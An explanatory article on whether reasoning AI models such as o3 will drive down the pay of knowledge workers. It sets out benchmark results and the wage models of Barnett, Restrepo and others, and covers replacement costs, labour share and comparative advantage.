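# Will reasoning AI make human intellectual labour nearly worthless? The economic argument, the evidence, and how professionals have responded

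## What is being claimed, and why did it gain force after 2024?

Intellectual labour, or knowledge work, is paid work whose main product is analysis, design, writing, code or decisions. It includes much of what lawyers, programmers, engineers, accountants and scientists do. For most of the computer age it seemed safe from automation, because machines took over routine clerical and factory tasks while people who could work through unfamiliar problems continued to earn well. Since late 2024, many of those people have come to doubt that this will last. They worry that AI will soon work through unfamiliar problems too, more cheaply than any person can, and that employers will then pay little or nothing for human expertise. The worry is older than 2024, but a new kind of AI model gave it force.

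### Reasoning models and the o3 announcement

A reasoning model is an AI language model trained to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. Earlier chatbots mostly answered straight away. Asked whether 391 is a prime number, they had to say yes or no based on patterns in their training text. A reasoning model can write out trial divisions until it finds that 391 is 17 × 23, and then answer. Developers produce this behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and each round of training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely.

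Reasoning models tend to give better answers when they work for longer, so a customer can buy a better answer by paying for more compute, the computing capacity that AI systems use. Working times have grown quickly. After the July 2025 mathematical olympiad, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an OpenAI researcher who said that o1, the company's first reasoning model, worked for seconds, a later research tool for minutes, and the model that attempted the olympiad problems for hours.

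OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 and announced its successor, o3, on 20 December. The best earlier score on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished problems written by experts for the research group Epoch AI, was about 2%. OpenAI reported a score of 25% for o3, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. On the programming contest website Codeforces, o3 ranked level with the 175th best of about 168,000 human competitors. In *o3 oh my*, the blogger thezvi cited a comparison between o3's rating of 2727 and the 2469 of the median gold medallist at the international programming olympiad for secondary-school students.

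The result that surprised AI researchers most was arguably on ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that its designers meant to be hard for machines and fairly easy for people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives 75.7% for o3 within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% for a version using 172 times as much compute. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, pointed out in a passage that Willison (2024) copied out that scores on these puzzles had taken four years to climb from 0% to 5%. (The o3 that OpenAI put on sale in April 2025 was not the version that ARC Prize had tested, so these figures belong to the history of the announcement rather than to a product anyone could buy.)

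The results alarmed people who solve problems for a living, though ordinary users had hardly noticed a change. The Obsolete Newsletter had argued earlier that month that AI was improving only slightly at everyday tasks and enormously at technical ones, so outsiders could not see the progress. Programmers and mathematicians could see it, and the tests were the ones by which they ranked each other. The same results also gave a reason for calm. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, observed that far more people could beat o3 at fixing faults in real software than could match it at FrontierMath. Most problems at work, unlike contest problems, do not arrive fully stated.

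Computer science students were among the first to react in public. Axios' *OpenAI's new o3 model freaks out computer science majors* (2025) collected a handful of posts from the first weeks. One user on X wrote that "CS grads might honestly be cooked", another that they might need to change direction, and a first-year student on Reddit asked what they were supposed to do now. Figures from the student job platform Handshake in the same article suggest that these posts did not represent final-year students as a whole, since less than half of them expected generative AI to make workers more productive. Less than a fifth expected it to create jobs. Computer science students also rose from 4.8% of the class of 2024 to 5.9% of the class of 2025, but they had chosen their subject well before o3 existed.

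Pascal Van Hentenryck, who directs an AI centre at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Axios that he "would not worry at all". He said machines would take over the tedious tasks, people would work at a higher level, and there would be more jobs because so much remained to build. He and the students agreed about what o3 could do but disagreed about what happens to people's pay when a machine can do their work, which cannot be determined from benchmark scores.

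### How far machine problem-solving has come

The scores of December 2024 now look modest. By July 2025, one of OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models had earned 35 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it announced hundreds more results from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems tried. Most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). On 20 November,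 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued by the Lean and Mathlib communities the next day, certifies that the proof is correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran separate checks, and his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists all 175,187 modules as compiling without an error.

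Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that any further problem of that rank would be solved by the end of 2026. This record is a reason to doubt career plans that depend on machines being unable to do certain tasks for decades. But Williams also raises the possibility that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a model could prove the hardest theorem and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics has an advantage over most paid work because a computer can confirm that a proof is right. No program will do the same for a merger negotiation or a school timetable that parents have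 to accept.

### Three claims that people run together

When people predict that AI will make thinking worthless, they may mean any of the following:

1. The price of particular intellectual tasks falls towards zero.
2. The pay of whole professions collapses.
3. Human wages in general fall below subsistence, the least pay on which a person can live.

Evidence that task prices have fallen is easy to find. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of finding solutions to ten open research problems at roughly $2,000 of model use. Most of the October results took an average of about three hours of computing by a premium version of ChatGPT, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The $2,000 does not cover people's work in choosing which problems to attempt and, with the model's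 help, preparing the ten solutions as manuscripts.

Because a job is more than any one of its tasks, making some tasks cheap need not ruin a profession. Take a tax adviser who charges $100 an hour and spends ten hours on each case: six searching the rules and drafting, and four questioning the client, weighing the options and taking responsibility for the return. If a machine does the searching and drafting for a few cents, the bill for a case drops from $1,000 to about $400. Suppose the advisers in a town used to handle 100 cases a year, or 1,000 hours of work. If the lower bill brings in 250 cases, they still work 1,000 hours and their pay need not fall. If the number of cases stays at 100, they are competing for 400 hours of work and will undercut each other. The outcome depends on how many people had been going without tax advice because they could not afford it, and on whether the machine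 later takes over the other four hours too.

Workers in one occupation can also lose their livelihoods while people in general grow richer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used such a case in September 2024 when he wrote that nobody today looks back "wishing they were a lamplighter" (quoted in Axios). Electric light ended that trade, but wages in general kept rising because there was plenty of other work that an electric lamp could not do. This history is good evidence that the loss of one occupation need not lower everybody's pay, but it doesn't show what would happen to pay if a machine could do the other work too.

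People who predict wages below subsistence usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the economically valuable work people do. For wages to fall that far, the machines would also have to be cheap and plentiful enough to undercut people at nearly every job, including physical and face-to-face work. Food and housing would have to stay expensive relative to what an hour of human work earns, even though the same machines would presumably be growing the food and building the houses. Someone can believe that most legal drafting will soon cost nothing and expect hard times for lawyers, yet still find the prediction about subsistence far-fetched.

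### How a market prices an hour of work

All three claims are about prices. In a competitive market, the price of an hour's work depends on its marginal product, the extra output from one more hour, and not on how difficult or admirable the work is. Suppose an engineering office earns $500 an hour with five drafters, $560 with six and $605 with seven. If drafters cost $50 an hour, the office hires the sixth, who adds $60, but not the seventh, who would add $45. All six receive $50, although they bring in an average of more than $93 each. Other offices make the same calculation, and together they bid for drafters until the last hour they hire adds about what it costs.

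So a machine can lower the pay of people whose work it doesn't do. If it displaces drafters elsewhere, they apply for jobs at this office, and the going rate falls for the six already there. Actual wages differ from the textbook prediction because of unions, professional licences, long contracts and employers with few rivals. Marginal product is therefore a better guide to the direction of pay over some years than to anyone's salary next month.

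The labour share is often treated in this argument as if it were the wage. It is the part of national income paid to people for their work, rather than to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and land. An economy with a fixed number of workers might produce $100 of goods and pay $60 of it in wages, a labour share of 60%. If AI doubles output to $200 and wages rise to $90, the labour share falls to 45%, but the average worker earns 50% more. If output instead reaches $2,000 and wages $120, the labour share is only 6%, but pay has doubled. A forecast that the labour share will shrink to almost nothing therefore does not by itself imply that workers will be poor. The shrinking share can still hurt them, however. In the last example, the owners of capital have more than fifteen times as much to spend as all the workers together, so the workers' doubled pay may not go far when both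 groups want the same scarce thing, such as a house in a good location.

Whether pay rises depends on whether the machine is a complement, which raises the value of a worker's hour, or a substitute, which lowers it. The same machine can be either, depending on the circumstances. Suppose a lawyer checks two contracts an hour at $50 each, so her hour is worth $100. With an AI tool that marks unusual clauses, she checks eight. If clients still pay $50 a contract, her hour is worth $400. But other lawyers buy the same tool, and the price of a check falls. At $20, her hour brings in $160, and the tool is still a complement. At $10, it brings in $80, and the tool has become a substitute, even though the software has not changed and she is four times as productive as she was without it. The dividing line is $12.50, the price at which eight checks bring in the original $100.

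Van Hentenryck's advice to students assumes that programmers will be better off. He expects demand for new software to be so large that its price will fall more slowly than each programmer's output grows. The students who thought their careers were finished were assuming either that the price would fall faster than output grew, or that AI would soon need no professional to check its work.

"Worthless" in this debate means only that nobody will pay much. Something can be useful and still cheap, like tap water. Alessandro Maria Masullo's work on the Riemann hypothesis may be another example of useful work that earns little reward. Williams reports that Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement, but the public heard of it a few hours after Alpöge's. Mathematicians were still working through the draft in late November.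 If it holds up, Masullo will have lost the distinction of being first, which is most of what the profession rewards, but readers may well learn more from 900 pages by a person than from 17 million lines of code. A person's own worth depends even less on wages. Small children, retired people and those who care for relatives at home earn nothing by what they do, and few would say that they matter less for it. But they live on somebody's income, and for most households that income is a wage.

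## Why might machines that can reason drive human pay down?

If a machine can do the same work as well as a person, an employer has no reason to pay the person more than the machine costs. This limit, the replacement-cost ceiling, is the simplest reason to expect AI to lower pay. Suppose a company pays a patent searcher $60 an hour, and a machine can do an hour's worth of searching equally well for $9, including the compute, the supplier's profit and the time somebody spends checking the results. Once employers trust the machine, the searcher will find no work at $60 an hour but might at $8.

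The machine's cost sets a ceiling on pay only where the machine does the work as well as a person. If an hour's worth of machine searching needs forty minutes of checking by an expert paid $60 an hour, the checking costs $40, and most of the cost of using the machine is then the expert's wage. Pay can also fall well below the ceiling where far more people offer to do searches than there are searches to do, because they will undercut each other even without a machine.

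Electric light limited what lamplighters could earn but affected pay in few other jobs, so a lamplighter's children could become clerks. A machine that can work through unfamiliar problems may limit pay for clerks and for most of the desk jobs they could retrain for, all at about the same time.

How well a searcher can live on $9 depends on what it buys. The same machines may have made food and clothing cheaper, but they may also have pushed up the price of land and electricity, and working out which effect is larger requires a model of the whole economy. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, and Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, have each modelled an economy with AGI. Pay ends up at the replacement-cost ceiling in both models, but in Barnett's that ceiling can fall too low to live on, while in Restrepo's the average worker earns at least as much as before.

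### Barnett's model: AI as extra labour

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a formula that economists have used for nearly a century:

Y = A·L^a·K^b

Y is the economy's total output, L the amount of labour, K the amount of capital (machines, buildings, roads) and A the level of technology. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and to capital. With a = 0.65, 1% more labour yields about 0.65% more output. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, which one finds by differentiating the formula with respect to L:

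wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b

Since a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour lowers the wage if nothing else changes. More capital or better technology raises it.

Barnett counts AGI systems as labour, since by definition they can do any job, including physical work and jobs that don't exist yet. Deploying them therefore has the same effect on wages as mass immigration by workers who can do any job.

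Suppose a = 0.65, close to labour's actual share of income in rich countries, and AI multiplies the labour supply by 100 while capital stays fixed. The wage changes by a factor of 100^(−0.35), or about 0.20, so a worker who earned $30 an hour now earns $6, even though the economy has grown twentyfold. Labour still receives 65% of all income, because the formula fixes its share, but people now make up only 1% of the labour force and receive 0.65% of income between them. The owners of the AI workers receive the rest of labour's share.

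Barnett points out that capital would not stay fixed, because AI workers could build factories too. Suppose capital also grows a hundredfold. The effect on the wage then depends on returns to scale, meaning whether doubling both labour and capital doubles output. If a + b = 1, it does, and the wage does not change. If a + b = 0.95, output grows less than a hundredfold, and the wage falls to 100^(−0.05), or about 79%, of its old level. Technology would have to improve by about 26% to undo that loss.

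| What grows | New wage as a share of the old | Technology needed to undo the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Labour ×100, capital fixed | 20% | 5 times better |
| Labour and capital ×100, a + b = 0.95 | 79% | 26% better |
| Labour and capital ×100, a + b = 1 | 100% | no change |
| Capital ×100, labour fixed, b = 0.30 | 398% | no loss to undo |

The sum a + b might be less than 1 because production needs land, which investment cannot copy. An economy that could copy everything it uses would have constant returns, just as two identical Earths would together produce twice as much as one. But when land is fixed, each new pair of worker and factory has a little less of it to use, and so adds a little less output.

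The pessimistic result depends on the assumption that something essential grows more slowly than the number of AI workers. In the first row of the table it is capital, and in the second it is land. In the third row everything keeps pace, and wages hold. The result also depends on treating AI as labour. In the last row, the same hundredfold growth is applied to capital (K) instead of labour (L), as it would be for any earlier machine, and the wage roughly quadruples. Barnett treats AI as labour because past technologies automated particular tasks, whereas AGI could replace people in all of them. That is fair for AGI. If a machine still needs people at some stage of the work, the effect on wages lies somewhere between the first row and the last, but the formula can't be used to work out where.

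### How fast can capital keep up?

Barnett expects AI workers to multiply faster than ordinary capital, at least at first. He gives the example that doubling the American railway network would take enormous planning and slow permitting, while the world's supply of compute doubles every few years. Recent growth has been even faster, as Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, it would grow a hundredfold in a little over four years.

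A hundredfold increase in labour is still a long way off, however. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier AI agents at the same time. The world has about 3.5 billion human workers, so even the top of the range would add only 5% to their number, or perhaps 20% if agents work round the clock. Efficient open models could run in the billions, but they are weaker. Barnett's argument also requires agents that can do every job, and no agent today can.

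*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, examines the same race between AI and capital when AI takes over only part of the work. It starts from a result by the economists Caselli and Manning that new technology cannot lower the average wage if investors will always supply more capital at an unchanged rate of return. Wages can fall only while capital is scarce, because its owners can then charge more for it, leaving less of the gain for workers.

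In one of their scenarios for 2030, AI does 12% of the economy's tasks at roughly two-thirds of the former cost. If capital is plentiful, the average wage is 5.5% higher than it would have been without AI. If capital responds as slowly as they think likely, the gain is only 1.9%, and if it responds even more slowly, the wage falls. Barnett's first row is an extreme case of the same effect.

Their most drastic scenario is more relevant to people who think for a living. In it, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs ends up 34% higher. Since the authors assume that wages would have grown by about 1.7% a year without AI, office workers would earn roughly what they earned in 2024. Nearly a fifth of them would be unemployed, which for most people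 is worse than a flat salary. Their labour would still be far from worthless, mainly because the model includes no rapid progress in robotics, so displaced office workers can move into physical jobs, which have become more valuable. Barnett, by contrast, considers AGI that could do those physical jobs too.

### Barnett's long run

Over a longer period, Barnett expects capital to catch up and wages to depend on whether technology improves fast enough to offset the limited supply of land. It has done so since the Industrial Revolution. Before then, innovation was slow, growing populations crowded onto limited farmland, and wages kept falling back to subsistence. Barnett thinks AI could speed up innovation enough to keep wages rising for many years, even after AGI. He is pessimistic because he believes innovation must eventually end. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would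 multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation ends, adding more AI workers and factories to the same land can only push wages down.

In the old agricultural economy, wages had a floor because when they fell below subsistence, people died or had fewer children, which made labour scarcer and pushed wages back up. AI workers would remove this floor, since their number does not depend on wages being high enough to feed a person. Their owners would keep adding them until an extra one earned only its running cost, mostly energy, and a person doing the same work could charge no more than that. Barnett thinks this replacement-cost ceiling could lie below the cost of keeping a human alive, because a machine that never tires gets more work out of the same energy.

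Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds don't come from the formula, which doesn't fit the longer-run prediction very well. For the wage to fall by nine-tenths with capital fixed, AI has to multiply labour by about 720. If capital keeps pace and a + b = 0.95, labour and capital must both grow by a factor of 10^20, which would require settling the solar system (Barnett does mention land there) and is too remote to affect anyone's career. If land counts for more, so that a + b = 0.8, a factor of 100,000 is enough. The Cobb-Douglas form also keeps land's share of income constant however scarce land becomes. If people and machines can't easily manage with less land, wages would fall sooner. The threat within a working lifetime therefore comes mostly from capital growing more slowly than labour,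 and it would ease as capital caught up.

Barnett is also writing only about wages. He expects that people could live well after AGI on dividends, government support or charity, and is broadly optimistic about their welfare.

### Restrepo's model: compute as the measure of work

Barnett's formula includes AI workers without specifying their cost. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) focuses on that cost. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's economic advisory council since May 2025, as the chapter discloses.) The model has two premises. The first is that AGI arrives, meaning that for every kind of useful work, some finite amount of compute can replace an hour of a person's effort. That amount might be huge, so automating everything would be possible but not necessarily sensible. The second is that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

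Restrepo then sorts work by whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more expensive, if the economy is to keep growing. He suggests that this includes producing energy, feeding and housing people, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows, without its price exploding. He suggests that this includes crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges, and may include academic economics.

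Machines eventually take on all types of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. If only people produced energy, it would stay scarce while compute expanded everything else, because the number of people is limited. An extra hour of energy work would become more and more valuable. Eventually it would be worth more than the compute needed to replace it, and somebody would switch compute to producing energy. Comparative advantage cannot keep such work for humans alone, because they could not supply enough of it. This argument does not apply to supplementary work, because its value may never rise enough to justify the compute.

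The effect of reasoning machines on pay is easiest to see in a made-up economy. Ten people live in a settlement that produces only baskets of food. Each basket takes an hour of field work and an hour of planning (what to sow, when to water, which pests to treat), and everyone can do either job. Without machines, five people work in the fields and five plan. Together they make five baskets an hour, or half a basket per person.

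Now machines arrive that can do an hour of planning with 2 units of compute and an hour of field work with 3, so a basket made entirely by machine uses 5 units. If the settlement has 500 units each hour, the machines alone make 100 baskets. The ten people should all work in the fields, because an hour of their field work saves 3 units and an hour of their planning saves only 2. Together they save 30 units, enough for six more baskets, which brings total output to 106. With 5,000 units, the machines alone make 1,000 baskets, and the people still add six.

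Restrepo proves that any economy meeting his conditions ends up working this way. He defines the compute-equivalent units (CEU) of a skill as the compute needed to replace an hour of the most compute-hungry work that people with that skill can do. In the settlement this is 3. If all work is a bottleneck and everyone has the same skill, output in the long run is

Y = p·(Q + CEU·H)

where Q is the total supply of compute, H the number of workers and p the output that one unit of compute yields, here a fifth of a basket. Before AGI, labour and machines multiply each other's usefulness, as L and K do in Barnett's formula, and each extra machine makes people more valuable. After AGI they simply add up. Where some supplementary work stays with people, the formula gains another term for their contribution. That term has a limit, because if such work became valuable enough, machines would take it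 over.

### Why pay stays positive while the labour share vanishes

A worker's pay in this economy is p·CEU, the value of the compute that the worker saves. In the settlement, that is three-fifths of a basket an hour. Pay never reaches zero, because compute used to replace a person cannot be used to make something else. It also stops growing, because adding compute makes the settlement richer without making any of its ten workers more productive.

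People in supplementary work do no better. If people still do a job in the long run that could be automated, it must be because they do it for less than the compute would cost. Restrepo thinks much of today's work might survive this way, with stable employment but flat pay.

Three-fifths of a basket is more than the half-basket each person earned before the machines came. Restrepo shows that in his model average pay can never fall below its pre-AGI level. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce exactly as much as they did before AGI. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. That is impossible if competitive markets already get the most out of everyone, so the workers must be earning at least as much as they did before AGI.

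This result also doesn't depend on how much compute machines need for work in general. If better software halves the compute needed for both jobs in the settlement, the ceiling on pay for an hour of field work falls from 3 units of compute to 1.5. But the compute needed to produce a basket of food also falls, from 5 units to 2.5, so the worker still earns three-fifths of a basket.

The model is much less comforting for intellectual workers when machines improve unevenly. Suppose five of the ten can only plan and the other five can only do field work. Planners then earn two-fifths of a basket an hour and field workers three-fifths. If reasoning machines become so efficient that an hour of planning takes a hundredth of a unit of compute, while field work still takes 3 units, a basket costs 3.01 units. Field workers then earn almost a whole basket an hour and planners earn 1/301 of one, but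 the average is still half a basket. Restrepo's result about average pay is thus compatible with intellectual labour becoming nearly worthless, provided that machines get much better at thinking than at everything else and the thinkers cannot do other work.

Restrepo's comparison with the past also makes AGI look too good for workers, because its baseline is an economy with no compute at all. In *Discussion*, a published response to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that nobody can assume workers would also benefit from the move from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. They are right. Many professionals now earn more because computers do the routine part of their work and leave them the part that only they can do. These professionals could lose all of that advantage and still earn more than their predecessors did before computers existed.

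Labour's share of income, meanwhile, shrinks towards zero as compute grows. In the settlement it is 6 baskets out of 106, or 5.7%, and with ten times the compute it is 0.6%. Restrepo calculates an upper bound on the real-world share by dividing the compute equivalent of all human work by the sum of that figure and the total supply of compute. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. At 10^17 each, 10 billion people amount to 10^27. Labour's share is then at most about 9% if the world's computers perform 10^28 operations per second, and at most about 0.1% if they perform 10^30.

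These figures are uncertain. Raising or lowering the brain estimate tenfold changes the 9% to 50% or 1%, and the more important number is how much compute an AI needs to do a person's job, which could be far less than a brain uses. The present is also a long way from either case. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the AI compute sold so far at more than 15 million times the capacity of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, for a total of about 1.5 × 10^22 operations per second. If the stock kept tripling every year, it would pass 10^28 in about twelve years, but with chips no more energy-efficient than the H100, running it would take about 350 times all the power humanity now uses. Thompson and colleagues doubt that growth can continue at the old pace, and note that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance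 per dollar fell from 48% in the decade to 2004 to 8% between 2008 and 2013.

In the past, a falling labour share may have helped workers. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in that share. They reason that when a country has plenty of capital, using it for more of the work can raise output enough to increase wages, even though workers receive a smaller share. Their data come from decades when machines took over some tasks and people moved to others, so the estimates are better evidence about the next few years of partial automation than about AGI.

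Pay could even keep rising after AGI if machines also do the research. In an extension of the model, Restrepo lets compute replace scientists as well, and technology then improves as long as compute grows. Better technology multiplies everything in the formula, including the worker's p·CEU, so wages rise without limit even as labour's share goes to zero. Barnett expects the same effect to keep wages up for a time. It may arrive slowly, since even in the drastic scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6% by 2030.

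### Why only one of the models allows wages below subsistence

Both models tie a person's pay to the cost of a machine that could do the same job, but they differ over what is scarce. In Restrepo's model, only compute and human skill are scarce, so a group of workers can always withdraw from the wider economy and produce as they did before. Barnett's long-run argument adds land, so people who own none cannot count on that option.

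The ten people in the settlement can grow five baskets an hour by working for themselves, so no employer can pay them less than half a basket an hour each, on average. But they need a field to do this. Suppose the owners of the machines would pay six baskets an hour to cover that field with solar panels. If the ten people rent the field, they cannot match that offer with the five baskets they grow, and they lose both the field and their fallback. If they own it, they can collect six baskets an hour in rent without working.

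Restrepo accepts that the argument about the zone without AI breaks down when other resources are scarce. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would also expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that combined income from wages and land would still rise. Households that rent could still lose out. Thompson and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that output keeps pace with labour and compute alone, since shortages of materials such as rare earths could limit it. They also question whether people would keep wanting more of everything in the same proportions as they grew richer. In Restrepo's model, compute keeps its value because there is always something worth making with it. If people had enough of what machines make and competed for houses by the sea instead, the link between pay and living standards would weaken.

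AGI could push average wages below subsistence, as Barnett concludes, and Restrepo's proof does not rule this out, because real economies depend on land and energy. But machines would have to bid up the price of those resources faster than they become more efficient at using them, and neither author has evidence about that. Neither explains what makes compute grow. Barnett lets AI workers multiply, while Restrepo derives the price of compute from what it adds to output but assumes that its supply will keep expanding.

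### Gradual and sudden transitions

Both long-run results could be right and still be little help in predicting pay over the next fifteen years. In Restrepo's model, how pay changes on the way to AGI depends on what holds automation back.

If the shortage is of compute, the transition is gradual. The software to automate a task exists, but the chips have more profitable uses, so employers adopt it only as compute becomes cheaper. A lawyer, for example, may search for precedents, draft contracts and argue in court, with each task needing more compute to automate than the last. Machines take on the searching first. While some lawyers still compete with them at it, pay slips as the price of compute falls. As lawyers move into drafting and court work, pay recovers and climbs until machines become worth using for drafting, and then the pattern repeats. Machines enter court work only when the compute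 to replace a lawyer's hour there costs the same as the hour itself, so pay reaches its final level without a crash. Total wages in the economy rise throughout.

If compute is plentiful and the shortage is of know-how, the transition is sudden. Employers switch to machines as soon as somebody works out how to automate a task, and lawyers who did that task lose it at once. Their pay may jump if the savings are large and their other tasks become more valuable, or drop if the savings are small. A group of workers' pay always drops when machines take over the last task that only they could do. They had earned a premium because everyone needed them and nobody could replace them, and they lose all of it at once.

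In a sudden transition, skills that machines cannot yet replace may pay extremely well until machines can replace them. High and rising pay is therefore poor evidence that a skill is a safe basis for a career, and someone who retrains for the best-paid remaining specialism may do so shortly before its pay falls.

Real transitions will probably mix the two, as Thompson and colleagues expect, because some tasks lack good software and others only lack cheap compute. Even a gradual transition might feel sudden. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If the same held for paid work, a task that now costs a hundred times more to do by machine than by a person would cost the same either way in less than two years.

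### Who receives the income

In both models, most of the income that workers lose goes to the owners of the machines, but neither model determines who they are. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Millions of people own shares in these companies, directly or through pension funds, so the income would spread beyond the five firms, though many households have no such savings.

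As remedies, Restrepo mentions a universal income funded from the gains, or treating compute as a public resource, like land or minerals, and sharing out its returns. Thompson and colleagues think workers may also need such transfers for political reasons. If wealth gave the owners of AI overwhelming political power, workers might no longer be paid their marginal product, as both models assume they are. Barnett is optimistic about welfare but does not rule out that people could one day lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. People who live on dividends or state payments depend on others continuing to honour their claims and, unlike workers whom the economy needs, cannot threaten to stop working.

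## What could keep human work valuable?

A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still pays the secretary to type, because typing would take time away from surgery. This is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when each does the work that requires it to give up the least, even if one of them is better at everything. Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, expects the principle to hold for machines too. However capable a machine becomes, time it spends on one task is unavailable for another. Owners would therefore use their machines where they are most productive and pay people to do the rest.

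Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 20 reports or settle 10 customer complaints, while a person can write one report or settle five complaints. The machine is better at both, but it could write two reports in the time it takes to settle a complaint, while the person could write only a fifth of a report in the time she takes. Now suppose a company has one machine and five complaints to settle in the next hour. Without an employee, the machine settles them in half an hour and writes 10 reports in the other half. If the company hires the person to write reports, the total rises to 11. If she settles the complaints instead, the machine can write 20. The company therefore gains by hiring her at any wage worth less than 10 reports.

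Tabarrok thinks there is a historical precedent for workers facing more capable competitors. Over three centuries, population growth, cities, transport and telecommunications put the average worker into the same labour market as tens or hundreds of millions of others, many of them better at any given task. Less skilled workers remained employable, specialised, traded with the more skilled and grew richer. He adds that workers have received 50–60% of output for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost everything people did for a living in 1800.

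That record is weaker evidence than it looks. Tabarrok attributes the apparent fall in labour's share since the 1990s to mismeasurement, because employers now pay more in health insurance and pensions. But Autor and Kausik count benefits as part of labour's share, and the official American series they cite still falls from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Economists disagree about how much of this fall comes from other changes in accounting. A more basic problem, which Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, pointed out in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is that no product has ever been made entirely without people. If one counts the work that went into the machines, and into the machines that made them, capital receives only about half the value of American computers and electronics. Past automation left people somewhere in the supply chain, but AGI, by definition,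 would not have to.

### When machines can be copied

The employee in the example saves the company half a machine-hour, so if a machine-hour rents for $60, she can earn up to $30. If the machine's owners build so many copies that the rent falls to 60 cents, she can earn up to 30 cents. Her comparative advantage in settling complaints is unchanged, but it determines only which work she does, not whether she can live on the pay. One reader made much the same objection in a comment on Tabarrok's essay, arguing that AGI doesn't have to be free to make human labour worthless, only easy to multiply and cheaper than keeping a person alive.

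Noah Smith, an economics blogger, replies to this on his blog Noahpinion by distinguishing the physical cost of running a machine from its opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever else it could be doing. Chips can become far cheaper to make while an hour of computing on them stays valuable, provided that something only the machines need, such as chips, remains scarce and the other uses remain worth paying for. In a repost of the original essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he explains that he had called well-paid human work possible, not certain, which is a milder claim than the headline makes.

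So far, the price of computing supports both sides. It fell steeply for decades, and Trammell described that trend pessimistically to Patel, saying that the value of a computation halves every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it almost as fast as engineers supply more. Recently the trend has reversed. Patel noted that an H100 chip cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, although the world had much more compute, because better models had made more valuable uses possible.

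A better model also does more of the employee's work in each hour. Suppose the machine still rents for $60 an hour but now settles 100 complaints in that time instead of 10. The five complaints she settles in an hour then save a twentieth of a machine-hour, so she can earn at most $3 an hour. Smith's argument therefore requires both that chips are scarce and that the value of a machine-hour rises at least as fast as the number of human hours it can replace.

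Comparative advantage also does not mean that any kind of work will be done only by people. Restrepo points out that David Ricardo's original example, with two countries and two goods, implies only that at least one country will specialise. If one country is very large, it makes both goods. Suppose a thousand machines and ten people face 5,000 complaints an hour. The people settle 50 and the machines settle the other 4,950. The price of settling a complaint is then two reports, which is what a machine gives up to do it, and the people can never get more than that. If all ten went home, the machines would only have to settle 1% more complaints to replace them.

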